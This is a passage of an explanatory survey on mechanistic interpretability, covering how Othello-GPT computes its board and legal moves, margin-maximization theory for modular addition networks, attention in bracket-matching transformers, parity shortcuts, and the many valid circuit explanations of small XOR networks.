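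The network also doesn't always compute the board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the predicted moves were all legal. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common as the game went on. It also happened when the probes had to be right on only 90 percent of the squares, or only on the squares that make the moves legal. Late in a game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler check may be enough. Editing the board still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. They therefore suggest that the network has more than one circuit for choosing moves.

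### Rules for particular squares

The 2024 interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* looked for the missing procedure by splitting the problem into two steps, working out the board from the moves and then the legal moves from the board.

For the first step, they traced one rule in detail. It concerns four neighbouring squares in a line, A4, B4, C4 and D4:

- If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the player who just moved.

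One neuron in the second layer applies this rule by pushing the representation of those three squares towards "yours". A neuron in the first layer suppresses that neuron if B4 is empty, using information from three attention heads about whether anyone has played there. The rule is only a guess, since a move to A4 might be legal because it traps discs along a diagonal, and then B4 can keep its colour. When the second-layer neuron fires wrongly, other contributions eventually correct the error, but the network takes more layers to reach the right answer. The same neuron does nothing for similar lines elsewhere on the board.

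The probes' predictions for individual squares often moved up and down over the first five layers. The researchers take this as a sign that many fallible rules are adding evidence for and against each colour. They acknowledge that the network might also contain a compact algorithm that they missed.

For the second step, they looked for neurons that detect the line patterns that make a move legal. A pattern consists of an empty square, one or more of the opponent's discs next to it in a line, and one of the player's own discs at the end. They found 610 neurons that each matched a group of patterns for one move with an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 boards. An F1 score of 1 means a neuron detects every case with no false positives.

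Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2 percent of all the patterns. With a cut-off of 0.9 and any kind of neuron allowed, the share was 90.6 percent. Both figures may understate the coverage. The researchers count 1,036 patterns, the number obtained by following every line from all 64 squares. But 76 of these begin at the four middle squares, where nobody can move because they are occupied from the start. If the shares are out of 1,036, they correspond to about 81 and 98 percent of the 960 patterns that can occur.

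The ablations are only weak evidence for the role of these neurons. Removing a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percent and changed the other moves' probabilities by 0.03 percent. The effect is specific but small, perhaps because several neurons support each move. In the last layer, removing one raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 percent, so those neurons normally lower it. The researchers suspect that this evens out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

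Other neurons respond to the number of moves so far, regardless of which moves were played. This is useful because corner squares, for example, can't be legal in the first few moves and are more often legal later.

### One rule in a thousand places

As with arithmetic in language models, it matters whether a short description covers all the rules. Readers of the Othello post raised this in the comments, and one compared the network with a program for checking legal moves. A processor running such a program performs a long series of small local checks. If it performed them all at once, nobody looking only at the checks would recognize the loop that produced them. Likewise, if a short recipe can generate all the rules, the network may be running a tidy algorithm in parallel.

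By this standard, the second step looks fairly tidy. The 960 patterns are all cases of one rule, and the neurons cover most of them. The network needs many copies of the rule because an MLP shares weights across positions in the list of moves, but not across squares of the board. Its design gives it no way to reuse on E7 what it has learned about A4.

The first step looks messier. The rule for A4 has exceptions that other rules must correct, and the researchers worked out only one such rule in full, so nobody knows whether the others share a common form. In another reply, a commenter argued that a collection of fallible rules may be close to the best a network of this shape can do. That is plausible because the network has few layers for so many moves, but the argument was informal.

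A chess network with a different design appears to do more than combine simple rules about the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that receives the whole board and treats each square as a token. They found that it represents the best moves for later turns and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on these representations. This does not show that Othello-GPT should have learned something similar, because Leela does not have to reconstruct the board and is trained to play good moves, not just legal ones.

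### Rechecking the board since 2025

Later researchers have mostly asked how solid the evidence for the internal board is and whether other networks learn one. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. Their method matched the models' features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99 percent accuracy. The models also learned very similar features, so the board representation is not peculiar to one network, though the models may compute it with different rules.

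According to earlier work summarized in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), even a transformer with one layer and one attention head develops a linear representation of the board, which becomes stronger with more layers. The paper automates the search for rules by fitting decision trees, sequences of yes-or-no questions, to individual neurons. This could show how much of the first step follows a common procedure, which a single worked example can't.

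A high probe score means little if most of the board can be predicted without the network. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculates how accurately someone could predict the board from knowing which player moved to each square, and when, without ever flipping a disc. Only accuracy above that level is evidence that the network keeps track of captures. The claim of an internal board still holds, and it is strongest for "mine" and "yours". The paper also found that the original network's top move was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions. That rate fell to 98.67 percent right after a player had to pass. The list of moves doesn't record passes, so the network has to infer whose turn it is.

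The method also affects which features researchers find. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares linear probes with sparse autoencoders, which learn to represent activations as combinations of a few features, without a predefined list of what those features are. The autoencoders found features for the colours of discs and also for their stability, which matters for controlling the board.

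Philosophers have also used these results. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls Othello-GPT a "compelling affirmative example" of a network with an internal model of something outside it. The bag of heuristics is consistent with this, because a network can compute the board with a patchwork of rules and still represent it accurately and depend on that representation.

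*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a more demanding test of whether a network has learned a world model. The researchers repeatedly train the network on small artificial datasets that fit the supposed model, then examine how it generalises to new cases. A network that has learned Newton's mechanics from planetary orbits, for example, should favour generalisations that obey Newton's laws. In Othello, two different lists of moves can lead to the same board with the same player to move. A network that relies on the board should treat the two lists alike when it learns a new task about the position. An accurate probe doesn't show that it will, because the network may also keep details of the order of the moves and use those instead.

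## Mathematical results: when training should yield a clean solution

In the cases so far, researchers trained a network and then worked out its algorithm. Theorists can instead derive, from the task and the network's design, which algorithms a network could use and which one training should favour. For modular addition and permutations, one derivation predicts neurons as clean as those in the tidiest accounts. For nested brackets and parity, other derivations show that the same network could solve the task in quite different ways.

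### The largest margin for a given size of weights

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why networks that learn modular addition end up with waves when other solutions exist. Their networks have one hidden layer, and each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. For inputs a and b, a neuron with input weights u and v and output weights t adds this to the logit of each candidate c:

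(u_a + v_b)² · t_c

Such a network can memorize every answer. To store 3 + 5 = 8, it needs two neurons. The first receives 1 if a is 3, plus 1 if b is 5. The second receives 1 if a is 3, minus 1 if b is 5. The difference between their squares is 4 if both numbers match and 0 otherwise, so output weights of ¼ and −¼ give the answer 8 a logit of 1 only for this question. With two neurons for every pair, 2p² in all, the network answers every question correctly without a general rule.

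The margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one, explains why training doesn't end there. A network's overall margin is its smallest lead on any question. Doubling all the weights multiplies every logit in this design by eight, so margins can be compared fairly only between networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem shows that if the penalty on large weights is very small, the network with the lowest possible training loss has nearly the largest margin that its size allows.

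Morwani and colleagues prove that, with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every network with the largest margin has two properties:

- Each neuron uses a single frequency, with u_a = λ cos(wa + φ), v_b = λ cos(wb + ψ) and t_c = λ cos(wc + φ + ψ).
- Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

Apart from the square, these are the simple neurons that McCracken and colleagues later fitted to ReLU networks, with the same relation between the phases. The largest margin, for weights of total size 1, is √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)). For p = 71, this is about 0.00046. The memorizing network, with its input and output weights balanced as well as possible, has a margin of about 0.00008, which shrinks relative to the largest margin as p grows.

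### The argument in outline

The margin is awkward to analyse because it depends on the worst question and the strongest wrong answer. Morwani and colleagues get around this as follows:

1. They replace the worst question with the average question, and the strongest wrong answer with the average wrong answer. Neither change can lower the result, so it is an upper limit on the margin.
2. The average is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons, so they can look for the best single neuron. Its contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in u, v and t. The limit on size applies to the sum of the squared strengths.
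3. They combine the best neurons into a network that has the same margin on every question and in which all wrong answers tie. For this network the average case is also the worst case, so it reaches the upper limit.

Step 2 produces the single frequency. Suppose a neuron contributes 1 when all its weight is at one frequency. If it splits its weight equally between two, each strength shrinks by a factor of √2 and each product of three strengths falls to about 0.35, so the two frequencies together contribute only about 0.71.

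Step 3 is why all frequencies appear. Modulo 7, the waves cos w(a + b − c) at the three frequencies add up to 3 for the right answer and −0.5 for each of the six wrong ones, a lead of 3.5. Without the third frequency, the right answer gets 2 and the best wrong answer gets 0.40, so the lead is 1.6, which is smaller even per frequency. The wrong answers also no longer tie.

The same argument covers other groups, including the permutations of up to five objects. Each neuron carries one irreducible representation, and every irreducible representation appears except the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every element. For five objects, the theorem requires 1,190 neurons, while most of the 128-neuron ReLU networks in the permutation dispute learned only two representations.

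### Why ReLU networks are a separate question

Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 500 squaring neurons on addition modulo 71. Its margin approached the predicted maximum, and almost all of each neuron's input weight was at one frequency. A ReLU network of the same width came close to this, with a typical neuron having about 90 percent of its squared input weight at its strongest frequency. In both networks the neurons were spread almost evenly over all the frequencies.

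The proof does not carry over to ReLUs because it relies on the square. Expanding (u_a + v_b)² gives u_a² + 2u_a v_b + v_b², and only the middle term depends on both inputs together. Because that term is a plain product, the contributions of the different frequencies separate in step 2. A ReLU turns one wave into a mixture of that wave and waves at multiples of its frequency, so a neuron may benefit from a second frequency. The missing tenth in the ReLU network may resemble the weak second wave that Yip and colleagues found.

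The theorem also uses an unusual penalty, which cubes the size of each neuron's weights and adds up the results. A squaring neuron's output also grows with the cube of its size, so dividing the same output among more neurons doesn't increase the penalty, and the network can spread over all frequencies. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares instead, which favours a few large squaring neurons over many small ones, so the theorem's conclusion need not hold. For ReLU neurons, whose output grows with the square of their size, ordinary weight decay is the matching penalty, but the analysis of the best single neuron is missing.

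Trained networks have matched the prediction about single neurons better than the prediction about the number of frequencies. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of 56 frequencies, and a ReLU network that Tan and colleagues trained used just one. These networks differed from the theorem's in several ways, including the penalty and, for the transformer, the share of the table used for training, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

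The theorem describes where training should end, and *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes how it gets there. The paper analyses two-layer networks of squaring neurons and finds that they learn the waves one at a time, pausing near a plateau before each new one. If training stopped partway through, the network would have only some of the frequencies. The paper introduces its analysis by describing the precise reason these waves emerge as an open problem.

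### Nested brackets without a visible stack

Bracket sequences are a standard test of whether a network can follow nested structure. The sequence "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. A program usually checks this with a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when the matching closing bracket arrives. After "[()", the stack holds only the square bracket, so the only closing bracket that can come next is "]". The clean equivalent in a transformer is an attention head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such heads.

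Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, worked out what attention has to do for the task. They considered a two-layer transformer whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, where depth is the level of nesting. Under mild conditions, such a network can predict perfectly at every length only if matched pairs cancel in the second layer:

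(attention to opening bracket) × (its value) + (attention to closing bracket) × (its value) = 0

Here, attention means the attention strength before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and value means the vector that the head copies, minus the average of its entries. In terms of the head's scores, this means that the difference between the score of an opening bracket and that of its partner must be the same for every closing bracket the head attends from.

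The proof repeatedly inserts the same matched pair of brackets into a sequence. If the pair does not cancel, its contribution grows with each copy. Because the network rescales the total to a fixed magnitude, the output eventually reflects only the inserted pair and the last bracket. But the right prediction depends on an earlier unmatched bracket, which no longer affects the output. A network that is right at every sequence length must therefore cancel the pair exactly.

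Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that pays the same attention to every position. Suppose that each opening bracket contributes a vector for its type and depth, and that its partner contributes the negative of that vector. Writing the depth as a small number, the sum for "[()(" is

[₁ + (₂ − (₂ + (₂ = [₁ + (₂

The sum encodes exactly the contents of the stack. From it, the following MLP can pick out the deepest bracket, here a round one, and predict that ")" is the closing bracket allowed next. A plot of the attention weights would be uniform grey and show no nesting. Networks that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed this way reached over 99 percent accuracy.

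To see which attention patterns ordinary training produces, they then trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and at most four levels of nesting. All the networks chose the right closing bracket at least 97 percent of the time, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack, and the patterns changed with the random starting weights. To measure this variation, the researchers trained 40 networks with information about position and 40 without, and added up the squared differences between the attention weights of two networks on the same sequence of 16 brackets. The average difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for attention patterns drawn at random.

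Restricting the first layer to type and depth, in one fixed format, reduced the average difference to 0.24. The theorem still allows such networks many different patterns, so training must have made some of them more likely than others. Other formats and learning rates produced other patterns, but most of these were not stack-like either.

The condition also predicts that networks violating it should fail on long sequences, where uncancelled pairs accumulate. On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, the networks did much worse than on short ones, and those further from balance were less accurate. The researchers then added a term to the training loss that penalizes a network if its predictions change when a balanced group of brackets is placed before the sequence. This brought the networks closer to balance and improved their accuracy on long sequences.

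So an attention map is poor evidence about these networks, whether or not it looks like a stack. Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for weights. Whichever weight matrix one picks, one can delete connections from a large enough transformer with random weights in two ways, producing two networks that share that matrix but behave differently. These results apply to methods that look at one part at a time, so they don't rule out a simple explanation of the whole network. Cancelling matched pairs is a good candidate because this one rule covers both stack-like and uniform attention. The failure on long sequences suggests that ordinary training learns the rule only approximately.

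### Parity without the steps

A machine that tracks a bracket stack or a running total updates its state one symbol at a time. Most transformers, like Othello-GPT, have too few layers to use a separate one for each step. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied how these transformers can reach the same result. An automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them with each new symbol. The researchers call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input.

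Parity is the simplest example. The automaton has two states, odd and even, and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. For the input 1 0 1 1 it goes through odd, odd, even and odd. A transformer needs only one layer for this. Its attention weights all earlier symbols equally, which gives it the number of ones so far, and its MLP determines whether that number is odd. For 1 0 1 1 the count is 3, so the answer is odd, and the network reaches it without computing the intermediate states.

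The layers can simulate a general automaton by combining steps in pairs. The first layer works out what each pair of neighbouring symbols would do to any state, the second does the same for groups of four, and the third for groups of eight, so a hundred symbols take seven layers. Liu and colleagues prove that a shortcut of this kind exists for every automaton with finitely many states, with a width that grows with the number of states. If the automaton breaks down into counters and resettable memory cells, a fixed number of layers is enough for any length of input. An automaton that tracks the permutations of five objects does not break down this way, and a fixed number of layers could handle it only if a long-standing conjecture in complexity theory were false.

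These theorems are about what a transformer can represent. To see what transformers learn, the researchers trained models with one to 16 layers to track 19 automata over sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99 percent accurate on new sequences. Training was unstable, though, and automata with a more complicated structure needed more layers.

The errors on unusual inputs support the counting explanation of parity. In training, each symbol was a 1 with probability one half, so about 50 of the 100 symbols were ones, and a count of 80 would practically never occur. An MLP that has learned from examples which counts are odd can't be expected to get 80 right. Accuracy fell when the researchers changed the share of ones and on sequences with counts that were rare in training. It also dropped sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM, which does update a state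 step by step, remained perfect on all these tests.

This is indirect evidence, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that trained networks match the constructions in their proofs. In the few trained networks they examined, some heads gave every position equal weight, as counting requires. In a network that tracked a position on a line with two ends, other heads picked out the most recent visit to an end, as one of the constructions does.

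Liu and colleagues could also steer training towards the step-by-step solution. When they had transformers write out each intermediate state and attend mostly to recent tokens, the networks kept perfect accuracy on unusual shares of ones and on longer sequences. The same design can therefore learn either algorithm, depending on the training setup. The shortcut for parity has just two operations, so it is shorter to describe than the step-by-step machine, but it works only for counts the network has seen. The pairing construction is little help for Othello-GPT because it requires the network's width to grow with the number of boards, and Othello has far too many.

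### Counting the explanations of one small network

Brackets and parity show that one task can have several solutions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether one trained network has a single explanation, using networks small enough to check every possibility. Their first example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

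They searched in two ways. First, they listed every part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and found 85 such circuits. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, so that each gate's output follows from the gates before it. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Second, they started from two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the formulas' intermediate values. They accepted a match only if activation patching always changed the output as the formula predicts. They found 159 matches in total, with at least one for each formula.

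Some of this variety is less serious than it sounds. XOR can be written as "at least one input is 1, and not both" or as "not (both or neither)". In another XOR network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, both formulas fit the same neurons, and the only difference is whether a high activation is read as "not both" or a low one as "both". Most people would call this one explanation in two wordings. Other differences are real. In the same network, either of two first-layer neurons can supply the "at least one" value, so the explanations disagree about which neuron matters.

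When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match. The search left out the larger circuits, so the true number of readings is higher.

Networks had fewer explanations when they had to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the total number of readings rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a lower loss had only modest effects. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

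XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A modular addition network must get thousands of sums right, and its neurons take many different values. Méloux and colleagues checked one larger case, a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone. This shows that redundancy persists in larger networks, but it is weaker evidence that the circuits follow different algorithms, since the researchers did not interpret them. They also doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would identify the right explanation, because a circuit with one more neuron may explain the network just as well.

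### Where to expect a single algorithm

The results suggest that a clean solution is most likely when the task treats all questions alike, the network sees nearly all of them in training, it is large enough to represent the best solution, and the penalty on large weights is small but nonzero. Modular addition comes closest to meeting these conditions. Even there, the results predict the form of the neurons but not which of the explanations matching that form a researcher will choose.

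Trained networks are most likely to differ in whatever the output does not constrain. In the bracket networks this was the attention pattern, and similar variation should appear wherever two parts of a network can compensate for each other. Networks should therefore agree more when compared by a condition they must all satisfy, such as the cancelling of matched pairs, than when compared part by part. A shallow network given long inputs will probably learn a parallel shortcut, which may be tidy but may also fail outside the range of the training data.

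None of the theorems covers arithmetic in language models, where some sums appear in the text more often than others and the neurons that handle them are also used for other tasks. The results on logic gates hint that additional tasks may reduce the number of possible explanations, but they come from networks with six hidden neurons.

The most direct experiment would train wide ReLU networks on the complete addition table with ordinary weight decay, lowering the penalty step by step. If margin explains what these networks learn, the number of frequencies should vary regularly with the penalty and the width, and networks with different random seeds should become more alike as the penalty shrinks. The theorem does not yet cover networks with attention, which are at the centre of the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza.
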